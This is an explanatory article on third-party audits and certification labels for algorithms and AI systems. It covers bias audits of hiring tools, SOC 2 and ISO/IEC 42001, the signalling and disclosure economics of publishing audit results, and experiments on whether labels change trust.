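# Third-Party Algorithm Audits as Trust Signals: What Published Results Show and When to Believe Them

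## What is a third-party algorithm audit, and what does the public get to see?

A third-party algorithm audit is an examination of an automated system, or of the organisation that runs it, by a body that neither built nor buys the system. The auditor compares the evidence with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. Companies commission such audits of hiring software, advertising systems and, more recently, large AI models, and they often publish the favourable conclusions as reports, certificates or badges. A published result then works as a trust signal, which people use to infer the quality of a product they cannot check themselves. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the auditor tested, what the auditor concluded, and how the company described the conclusion.

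### One audit, from contract to press release

Larkfield, an invented software company, sells a tool that scores job applications, and employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. Customers have begun to ask whether the tool is biased, so Larkfield hires an audit firm. The contract limits the audit to bias by sex and race in version 3.2 of the tool, as used to score shop job applications from January to June. It does not cover age, disability, or whether high scorers turn out to be good employees. The auditor will see documents, test results and samples of data, but no code.

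Larkfield's own data scientists run the bias test on 40,000 applications to two retail chains. The tool selects 30% of men and 25.5% of women for interview. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, is therefore 0.85, above the contract's pass mark of 0.80. About 6,000 applicants never stated their race, so the race calculation excludes them. The auditor reads the documentation, interviews staff, recalculates a sample of the figures and signs an opinion that Larkfield's bias testing of version 3.2 met the criteria for the period. A note to management lists the missing race records as something to fix.

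Larkfield's marketing department then issues a press release headed "Independent audit confirms our hiring AI is fair" and puts a badge on the home page. In November a hospital's personnel manager sees the badge and buys the tool, now at version 4.0, to shortlist nurses, believing that outside experts have shown it to treat every applicant fairly. It may do so, but the auditor looked at an older version, other jobs and only two characteristics. The auditor's opinion was about the company's testing, but the marketing department presented it as a verdict on the product.

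The story follows real practice up to the auditor's opinion. The audit firm BABL AI describes its procedure in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the British government's website. It designed these audits for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. As in the story, the company carries out the bias assessment itself and uploads the evidence to a portal. The auditors inspect the evidence, interview employees, observe some of the analysis and check selected samples of the data, then give an opinion of "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail". Before an audit begins, BABL AI asks prospective clients whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify and gives guidance to those that have not, so unprepared companies may never reach the stage at which they could fail. BABL AI also concedes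 that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

### Who counts as a third party

In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's system or sends someone to do it. In a third-party audit, the examiner has no part in the sale, though the audited company may still pay for the work. ISO/IEC (2025), issued jointly by the two main international standards bodies, uses "third-party" in this wide sense when it classes the certification of AI management as a "third-party conformity assessment activity".

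Researchers who study algorithms often define "third-party" more narrowly. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the organisation being audited. Its standard example is ProPublica's analysis of a score that the company Northpointe sold for predicting reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The paper classes audits under contract as second-party, which would include Larkfield's.

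The job-screening company pymetrics paid academic researchers to audit its system, and the resulting paper passed peer review. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many members of the research community then signed an open letter against the company's marketing of a "third-party audit", because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the wide definition, readers can learn very little from the phrase about an auditor's independence, meaning freedom from interests and pressures that could shape the findings or their publication. They still have to ask who paid for the audit and who could have stopped the report.

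### Evaluation, audit, assurance, certification

Companies use "evaluation", "audit", "assurance" and "certification" almost interchangeably in announcements. An evaluation is a measurement, such as the 0.85 that Larkfield's data scientists arrived at for the tool. An audit adds a judgment, which a qualified person makes by comparing evidence with a criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a systematic process of this sort and uses "assessment" for any effort to determine a system's properties, however informal. The purpose of an audit is assurance, an independent conclusion that raises a reader's confidence in someone else's claim. In certification, a body formally states that a system or an organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed term and often with a label to display.

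How much an audit can support depends partly on its scope and criteria. The scope is what the audit covered, including the system and version, the use, the people affected, the property tested, the period and the auditor's degree of access. The criteria are the rules or thresholds the auditor applied, and a poor system can pass if they are lenient. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, credits the legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu with coining "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system. The NTIA says an audit should at least be able to validate a company's claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it.

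Evidence ranges from an employee's word to tests the auditor runs independently. The opinion is the auditor's conclusion, and its wording indicates how much work the auditor did. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor has done extensive work and states, in effect, "we find that it complies". Under limited assurance, the auditor has done less and states only that nothing they saw suggests it doesn't comply. Readers can easily take too much from a limited assurance opinion, because an auditor who checks little will also find few problems.

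Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for audits of leading AI developers on which limited assurance typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The level that corresponds to reasonable assurance takes months or longer and draws on internal documents and staff interviews across several departments. Even at that level, they expect auditors to catch mistakes more readily than deliberate deception. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, known as the "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud even though the auditors' mandate is much more limited.

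### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

AI companies that advertise outside scrutiny often cite one of two kinds of assessment, both of which examine the organisation more than the algorithm. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's report on how a service company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but the company chooses which of these to include, so two SOC 2 reports may have little in common. A type 1 report covers a single date, while a type 2 report covers a period and includes an opinion on whether the controls worked during it. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that writes the standards, says in the *Journal of Accountancy* article *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 "is not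 a certification". It is an opinion signed by a licensed accountant, with the same strong level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, but on a narrow subject. The company also partly sets the standard it is judged by, since the auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

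ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO/IEC (2023) wrote it for organisations that provide or use AI products, and it requires them to set up, maintain and keep improving such a system. The audit firm Sensiba describes the two stages of a certification audit in *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* Auditors first review the documented policies, check that the organisation understands the requirements and identify gaps, then look at whether practice matches the documents. In July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, added requirements for the competence and consistency of the certifying bodies.

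Neither instrument certifies that a model's outputs are safe or fair. Larkfield could hold both, protect its data well, and have a diligent AI risk committee, yet still sell a tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. A good management system makes it more likely that someone at Larkfield would look for the problem, but it is only evidence of how the company operates. A buyer who wants to know whether the rankings are fair needs a test of the tool's output.

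### The forms in which results appear

The fullest form of disclosure is the complete report, which gives the scope, methods, results and exceptions, so that a competent reader can check the reasoning. The pymetrics paper came close, with full methodology and results. Even a complete report usually omits what the company declined to put in scope and any earlier audits that went badly. Complete reports also tend to go to a restricted readership. A SOC 2 report, for example, is for customers, business partners, regulators and others who know the system well enough to interpret it. Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025) is marked for restricted use. The auditor's own report starts on page 6 and the description of the system on page 10. The tables of tests start on page 24 and run for some fifty pages.

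Summaries cut those fifty pages first. The AICPA offers a short form, SOC 3, for readers who do not need the detail, and its brochure *Service Organization Control Reports* recommends it for marketing. Summaries of bias audits typically give the headline ratios and leave out how the company chose the data or what it fixed before the final count. BABL AI publishes its criteria with each public summary, so readers can at least see what the auditors tested for. Even in their own ambitious scheme, Brundage and colleagues accept that the public will normally see only summaries and redacted versions, because a full report on an AI developer would contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. The full text would go to the board and in some cases to regulators. This is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on whoever decides what to leave out.

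An opinion letter is even shorter, often a page or two. It preserves the auditor's exact wording, which makes it more useful than a longer summary by the company's marketing staff. It normally includes the criteria and the period covered, but omits the evidence: how many cases the auditor sampled, what failed, and how much of the audit relied on interviews.

A badge leaves out nearly everything in the report behind it. AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026) allows any organisation that has received a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report to use the general SOC logo, although SOC 1 concerns controls over financial reporting and has little to do with the safety of customers' data. A visitor who sees only the logo cannot tell which report the organisation received, which subjects it covered or whether the accountant noted exceptions. The logo expires twelve months after the date of the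 report. The language used to promote these reports can also be loose. The audit firm A-LIGN warns clients that a certification statement must not imply that a product or service has been certified, but then supplies a press-release template that congratulates them on "earning their SOC 2 certification", which Pawlicki says does not exist.

Developers usually report outside audits of large AI models in a paragraph of the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. They may state that an outside group tested, for example, whether the model could help with cyberattacks. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that such passages often omit the method, sometimes mention outside testers only in general terms, and in some cases don't name them, so readers can't ask them about the tests.

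### How much auditors disclosed in 2022

A field scan by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini is the best early measure of how little audit work becomes public. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in algorithmic auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and collected 152 survey responses, 56 from people who had taken part in an audit. When they asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied a link to any documentation and four to results. Several explained that agreements with clients required confidentiality. The count is rough, since some auditors with public work may not have supplied a link, and 90 of the 152 respondents were in the United States. Still, 16 of the 43 listed being able to publish a report as an unmet need.

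Most respondents (82%) wanted the law to require disclosure, though they split almost evenly between releasing the full code, methods and outcomes and releasing only key metrics. Publishing did not seem to hurt an auditor's standing, since every individual whom several respondents named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. The obstacle to disclosure was commercial. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms under contract, told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

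The scan also found weaknesses that a published opinion would rarely reveal. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, so two firms could both report a pass after doing quite different work. 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the client did not make, and 65% had no commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time. The field was young when these figures were gathered, before New York's law took effect and before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and many more standards have appeared since. But Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the leading AI models still typically work under private contracts, and that neither the public nor regulators usually see the terms.

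## Why do companies pay for audits and publicise the good results?

Buyers of hiring software can rarely tell whether a tool is fair. A vendor's own assurance helps little, since every vendor gives the same one. A vendor with a good tool therefore has reason to pay for evidence that a vendor with a bad tool could not or would not produce. An audit can be such evidence, but only if passing is much more expensive for a vendor with a bad tool.

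### What it costs to pass

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this condition for job applicants. An employer can't observe in advance how productive applicants will be, but can observe their education, which they choose and pay for. Education separates the more productive applicants from the less productive only if the more productive need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from a degree.

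In Spence's numerical example, workers produce either 1 or 2, and the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive workers y*/2. The less productive workers don't reach it if 2 − y* is less than 1, which requires y* to be above 1. The more productive workers do reach it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2. If y* is below 1, everyone reaches it, and if it is above 2, no one does.

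The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose a published pass brings a vendor extra sales worth $500,000. A vendor with a sound tool spends $100,000 on fees, staff time and small repairs, and comes out $400,000 ahead. A vendor with an unsound tool would have to spend $700,000 to pass, so it would lose $200,000 and doesn't seek an audit. Buyers can then safely infer that a tool that passes is sound.

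Now a lax auditor enters the market, who accepts the client's own figures and lets the client narrow the scope. The unsound vendor's cost falls to $200,000, it gains $300,000 by passing, and both vendors buy the audit, so buyers learn nothing from a pass. A strict auditor can have the same problem if the contract is large enough, since a $1 million contract makes even the $700,000 worth spending. Buyers still benefit if the vendor spends that money on repairing the tool, because the tool is then sound by the time it passes, but not if the vendor spends it on consultants and repeated tests until the figure comes out right.

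In Spence's model, employers see how the people they hired turn out and revise their beliefs, so they eventually notice a useless signal. This correction is much weaker for hiring software. An employer rarely finds out that a tool ranked good applicants too low, because those applicants work somewhere else. A worthless audit could therefore keep bringing in its $500,000 for years.

Spence adds that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job but not others, because its cost may depend on one ability but not another. A SOC 2 report presumably costs less for a company that already protects its data well, so it is some evidence of good security. But there is no obvious reason why having a fair model would make the report cheaper.

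TRUSTe, a well-known example of a lax certifier, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that such certifiers did little to verify whether sites deserved trust, so untrustworthy sites were especially keen to apply. In an earlier account, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he compared a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. He found that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the others. Visitors would therefore have done better to treat the seal as a mild warning, whereas a pass from the lax auditor in the worked example was merely uninformative.

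TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true. A certifier that turns away 12% of its applicants can still have a poor set of clients if the applicants are bad enough, and a site can change its privacy policy without becoming a safe place to download software.

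### Why silence should count against a company

If companies with good results publish them, buyers might also draw conclusions about the companies that publish nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds anything up to 100 apples, and the seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to state the true number.

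When there are several sellers, disclosure spreads step by step from the best seller downwards, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five vendors sell hiring tools worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to customers who can't tell them apart and so pay the average, 6. The vendor of the best tool publishes an audit that proves its quality. The other four tools are worth 5 on average, so customers will now pay only 5 for them, and the vendor whose tool is worth 8 gains by publishing too. That leaves three tools with an average of 4, and the vendor of the best of those publishes. Eventually every vendor except the worst has published without any law requiring it, and customers can infer that the silent vendor's tool is the worst.

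Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody reading a vendor's website can do.

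Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. A sales page that displays three good audit results is similar, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many observations exist, while a visitor to the page doesn't know how many results the company has.

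In practice, many sellers don't disclose their quality. Dranove and Jin (2010) review the research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and list the assumptions that unravelling needs, several of which are doubtful for AI products. One is that disclosure is free. If an audit costs 1.5 in the example above, the vendor whose tool is worth 4 would keep only 2.5 after publishing, less than the average of 3 that customers would pay if it stayed silent alongside the worst vendor. Sellers must also know their own quality, and a company that has never tested its tool for bias has no result to conceal. Finally, buyers must notice when a seller is silent and assume the worst.

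In a laboratory game that Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) describe in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player knows a fact and decides whether to reveal it to another. Informed players revealed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the others to react, and on average their expectations were correct. A company may well be right, then, to expect that a missing audit will go unnoticed.

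Dranove and Jin report similar behaviour in real markets. Before an American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left out the fat content. These dressings still varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once the law forced disclosure. Only about half of American health plans voluntarily reported their quality through a national assessor. Cost wasn't the main reason others didn't, since some plans went through the assessment and then told the assessor not to publish their names with the results. The plans that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped, so a customer who treated unpublished results as proof of a bad plan would often have been wrong.

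### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

So far the auditor has reported what they found, but certifiers are businesses too, and they decide how much detail to give. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in a range of settings a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose the five vendors can prove their quality only through one certifier, who gives them all the same pass. Customers will pay 6, the average value, for a tool with the pass, but they assume that any tool without it is the worst one, worth 2. Every vendor will then pay up to 4 for a pass, so the certifier can collect 20 of the 30 that customers spend, even though customers have learned nothing about the tools.

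A pass-or-fail badge is not necessarily a product of this kind. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out in *Coarse Grades* that a mediocre firm has little reason to pay for an exact score but may well pay for a pass that it shares with better firms, so simple grades bring in firms that would otherwise stay out. They find that, under plausible conditions, a certifier who wanted to inform the public as fully as possible would publish only passes and fails. Where the certifier sets the pass mark, and whether any applicant ever fails, therefore matter more than whether the badge includes a score.

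A certifier can also profit when some sellers don't know their own quality. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a profit-maximising certifier and find that its best arrangement leaves some sellers uninformed. Sellers with bad results can then pass for sellers who never had a result, so not all results are disclosed.

Competition between certifiers might help, and in Lizzeri's model it can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less hopeful, citing theoretical work in which having several certifiers makes matters worse because sellers shop around for a favourable verdict, especially when outsiders can't see which certifiers a seller has approached.

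### What one pass is worth if failures stay private

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show roughly how much shopping around can matter. Suppose that half of all hiring tools are sound, and that an honest but imperfect auditor passes a sound tool with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. If each company has exactly one audit, then out of 100 tools, 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones pass. A buyer who sees a pass should raise their belief that the tool is sound from 0.5 to 45/60, or 0.75.

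Now suppose each company hires three auditors whose errors are independent and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. A sound tool fails all three audits with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so its owner has a pass to show 99.9% of the time. An unsound tool fails all three with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so its owner has a pass to show 65.7% of the time. The buyer's belief that a tool with a published pass is sound should now be 0.999/(0.999 + 0.657), or about 0.60. The pass has lost more than half its value as evidence, even though the auditors are as careful as before and the published report may be identical.

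| What the buyer knows | Probability if the tool is sound | Probability if unsound | Belief that the tool is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit took place, and the tool passed | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Three took place, and the company shows one pass and hides the rest | 0.999 | 0.657 | 0.60 |
| Three took place, with one pass and two failures | 0.027 | 0.441 | 0.06 |
| Three took place, and the tool passed them all | 0.729 | 0.027 | 0.96 |

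The third row shows what the company gains by hiding its two failures. A buyer who knew about both would be almost certain that the tool was unsound. With ten attempts, a single published pass would be almost no evidence that a tool was sound, since 97% of unsound tools would pass at least once. Dranove and Jin cite the same effect from research on credit ratings, where shopping for ratings and disclosing them selectively can bias the published ratings even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

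Real audits are less independent than this. If all three auditors use the same test on the same data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a company gains less by trying again. A company may also fix its tool after failing an audit, in which case the later pass reflects a real improvement. But a company can also get several attempts out of a single auditor by running the tests privately first, then asking for an audit of only the job types, dates or groups where the figures look good.

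A company can make a pass informative again by committing to publish whatever the auditor finds. Suppose a published failure would cost it $1 million in lost business. The expected loss is then $100,000 for a company with a sound tool and $700,000 for one with an unsound tool. These are the same two costs that made the audit informative in the earlier example. A company that can bury a failure risks only the fee. If the fee is $50,000, a 30% chance of gaining $500,000 is worth three times the fee on average, so the audit is a good bet even for a vendor that knows its tool is unsound.

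When pymetrics paid for an audit, it risked bad publicity. Its auditors, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that their contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any fault. They had also agreed beforehand not to question its choice of fairness measure, so pymetrics took that risk only on questions it had helped to define.

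### What companies gain from an audit

In signalling theory, an audit is a way to win sales, but companies have other reasons to commission one, some of which don't require publishing the results.

The most openly stated reason is to answer critics. Kevin Parker, a former chief executive of the hiring-technology company HireVue, gave this reason in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*: "We want to ease their concerns." A company under public attack especially needs an outsider's opinion, since few people will take its own word.

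Companies also pay for audits to win business customers. For example, pymetrics ordered a report from its auditors to distribute to its clients, and the two sides agreed to write an academic paper only afterwards. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major obstacle to large companies adopting AI, and notes that some AI suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation for losses to keep up sales. An audit report is a much cheaper way to reassure customers. Some buyers require certification before they will do business. Many American health insurers, for example, refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without accreditation (Dranove and Jin). Once every supplier needs a certificate to compete, though, having one no longer distinguishes a supplier from its competitors.

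Expecting to be sued or investigated is a harder motive to document, because companies seldom announce it. The choice of audit criteria offers a hint. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics followed the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection and is the source of the 0.80 pass mark in Larkfield's contract. An audit against a regulator's standard gives the vendor, and the employers who use its tool, a dated record of the check. The pymetrics audit is a weaker defence of the tool in general, because the auditors did not examine whether high scorers on the company's games went on to do their jobs well.

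Insurance might eventually give companies another reason to pay for audits. Tomei and colleagues note that cyberattack insurers reward good security with lower premiums and turn away customers whose security is too poor. An insurer that covered losses from AI could use audit results in the same way. But Tomei and colleagues think insurers will need legal and technical advances before they can price AI risks well, so for most AI companies lower premiums are not yet much of a reason to pay an auditor.

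Finally, a company can learn something useful about itself from an audit, whether or not anyone outside reads the results. Wilson and colleagues found that no software control prevented a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without checking it for bias. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable protection. Once results are public, however, companies have reason to focus on what the published results measure. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American nursing homes after the government began to publish some of its quality measures. The homes improved on the published measures, but not significantly, and got worse on the unpublished ones.

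### Why companies keep results to themselves

Companies have an obvious reason to keep a bad result quiet, and legal risk strengthens it. If Larkfield's impact ratio had been 0.70, the audit report would have helped any rejected applicant who sued and shown that the company knew about the problem. Even a good result offers uncertain legal protection. Tomei and colleagues warn that current fairness measures often don't match legal standards, so a tool could pass its audit and still break the law.

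Companies with respectable results may also prefer to say nothing. To protect its trade secrets, pymetrics kept its source code, data and internal manuals confidential even in an unusually open audit. A vendor with a strong reputation may gain too little from a certificate to bother with one. Dranove and Jin collect several less obvious reasons from the theoretical literature:

- A company that publishes an unusually good result this year may have to publish a more ordinary one next year, when its luck has evened out.
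- Two competitors may both stay silent because customers who could compare their products precisely would push them into a price war.
- A favourable comparison can draw attention to a danger that all the products share. Cigarette makers have been reluctant to publicise long-term harms even if their own brand is less harmful than others.

A company worried about what an audit would find may be safest not testing at all. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a duty to disclose discourages sellers from gathering information, and suggest that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI company with the same duty could leave its tool untested for age or disability bias and then truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

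## Do published audits and labels change what users, buyers and investors do?

Many people say they would trust an AI system more if it had a certification label. It is much less clear whether a label changes what they do, because most experiments describe an imaginary system and measure only answers to a questionnaire. In studies that more closely resembled a real decision, the label made little measurable difference, or mattered less once people had seen the system at work. A trust signal is useful only if people trust a thorough audit more than a superficial one, and few researchers have studied whether they do.

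### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested the Digital Trust Label, which grew out of work by the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative. To earn the label, a company has outside auditors check its digital service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. After learning about the label, they rated both systems again, assuming each had earned it.

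With a label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones, so people still trusted labelled high-stakes systems less than unlabelled low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes systems and 4.6 points for the low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues describe these effects as small to medium (standardised sizes of 0.27 to 0.51), but those figures compare the average change with how much the changes varied between people. Compared with the spread of the original trust ratings, the gain in trust was about 0.3 standard deviations for both kinds of system.

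The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without a label. Before the second rating, participants had scored the importance of the label's criteria and said whether a label would make them more willing to accept an AI's decision. They could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which may explain some of the nine-point rise.

In twelve longer interviews before the survey, eleven people understood "security" roughly as the label defines it, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", which covers equal treatment and a ban on price discrimination based on data. Survey participants still gave this criterion an average importance of 81 out of 100, higher than reliability. Many people may value a promise of fairness without knowing what the auditor checked. In the survey, 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, but only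 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI.

A later set of experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), fixed the main weakness by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. They then used seven-point scales to rate their cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, and their affective trust, the belief that it is well-meaning and honest. They were also asked whether they intended to use such systems.

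In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points and intention to use by 1.10. In the second, with 232 people recruited the same way, the same label raised them by 2.06 and 2.21. The effects were about twice as large in the second experiment even though the two were nearly identical, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the label's true effect.

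The third experiment is more dependable because its 846 participants were sampled to resemble the UK population. The label raised average cognitive trust from 4.27 to 5.06 and average intention to use from 3.40 to 4.04. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the label moved the average person from mildly unwilling to neutral. The effect was about the same for a music recommender as for the hiring tool.

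Each participant in the third experiment also rated another system, which had no label in any group. People who saw a label on the other system rated this unlabeled one 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labels, and were less inclined to use it. One company's certificate might therefore take some business from its uncertified competitors. But the researchers told participants that the system "has not received a certification label". Real vendors don't announce this, and in the laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin, many players failed to draw the right conclusion when information was withheld. The experiment shows that people rate a system lower when they know it lacks a certificate, but not that they would notice this on their own.

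"Intention to use" is also an odd measure for hiring software, because applicants seldom choose the tool that screens them. The experiment did not include the employers who do.

### Labels that made little difference

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked people to put a sum of money on their trust, though the money was imaginary. The 520 participants, recruited in Germany, pictured themselves inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand to an adviser at an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives the inheritance as €10,000, but the questionnaire and all the results use the larger figure.) The researchers assigned each person to one of four advisers:

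- an AI adviser with no information about quality checks
- the same AI with a certificate from the TÜV AI.Lab, part of an organisation that Germans know for inspecting cars
- the same AI with a mathematical proof that it takes clients' risk preferences into account
- a human adviser with a professional certificate

| Adviser | People | Mean investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
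| AI, no quality information | 129 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | 130 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically proven | 133 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | 128 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI groups were well within what chance would produce, for both investment and trust. The paper's subtitle presents formal verification as possibly "decisive for investment behavior", and its abstract highlights the higher median for the proven adviser, but the statistical tests don't support an effect of verification.

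The experiment still leaves open the possibility that certificates have a useful effect. The certified AI received €2,781 more on average than the uncertified one. Individual amounts varied so widely that, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect could lie anywhere between €5,000 less and €10,000 more. An increase near the upper end would be valuable to a bank, since it applies to each customer.

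Quality assurance did raise one measure, how well people felt they understood the adviser. The average on a five-point scale was 2.95 for the plain AI, 3.16 for the certified one and 3.30 for the proven one. But people knew hardly any more about how it picked investments.

An earlier online study, *In seal we trust?* by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), also found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This might be because a trusted issuer makes the system seem more trustworthy, or because people who trust institutions are also more willing to trust AI. Participants most wanted formal verification, although they understood seals for it least well.

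### Who people want as the certifier

If people trust a label only when they trust its issuer, companies need to know which issuers people trust. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 404 people in the UK. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would approve of one possible certifier for eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing, reading medical images and pricing insurance. All participants read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

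Government scored 4.79, non-governmental organisations 4.47, commercial third parties 4.19 and companies that certify themselves 4.17. Government's lead over the last two was statistically significant overall, but it came from uses in health and public safety. In finance and social services, people had no clear preference.

The near tie at the bottom matters most for the audits companies buy today. Larkfield's auditor is a commercial third party, and participants approved of such firms no more than they approved of companies certifying themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have grasped the difference, perhaps assuming that a company that certifies itself has an ethics board or other internal controls. Participants may instead have understood the difference well and thought a paid auditor was hardly more independent. The study doesn't show which explanation is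 right, and it measured approval of the certifier, not trust in the certified system.

People who had longer to think did care about independence. The interviewees in Scharowski and colleagues' study wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, which would rule out most commercial audits. Many people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body that issues AI labels. One distinguished between trusting AI and trusting a label; a company that displays a badge needs both kinds of trust. Some also worried that technical figures on a label would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them.

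OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services to businesses, summarises research in which experts and lay users agreed that high-risk AI needs stricter rules. They wanted mandatory certification for the specific context of use, tests under real conditions, frequent rechecks and more government oversight. The experts added that in medicine a certifier should assess how well the doctor and the AI perform together. These requirements are more specific than anything the labels in the experiments covered.

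### Why the results differ

Much of the label's effect may come from the text next to it. In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group, then asked whether the system was competent. Participants knew almost nothing else about the system, so agreeing was close to repeating what they had just read.

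Tausch and colleagues were more candid about what their labels meant. They told participants that certification of the adviser, called FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". For the proven adviser, they warned that the proof did not guarantee proper standards and processes. These warnings may have cancelled the effect of the label, but this is a guess, because neither team compared the same label with and without a warning. It is important to test because, if it is right, a company that honestly describes the scope of its audit gives up much of the commercial benefit, and so has a reason to be vague.

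Familiarity with the issuer does little to explain why results differ between studies. Most Germans know the TÜV, yet its certificate had no clear effect, while British participants responded to a label from an unnamed foundation. Trust in the issuer may still matter within a group of people, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, even if it doesn't explain the differences between studies.

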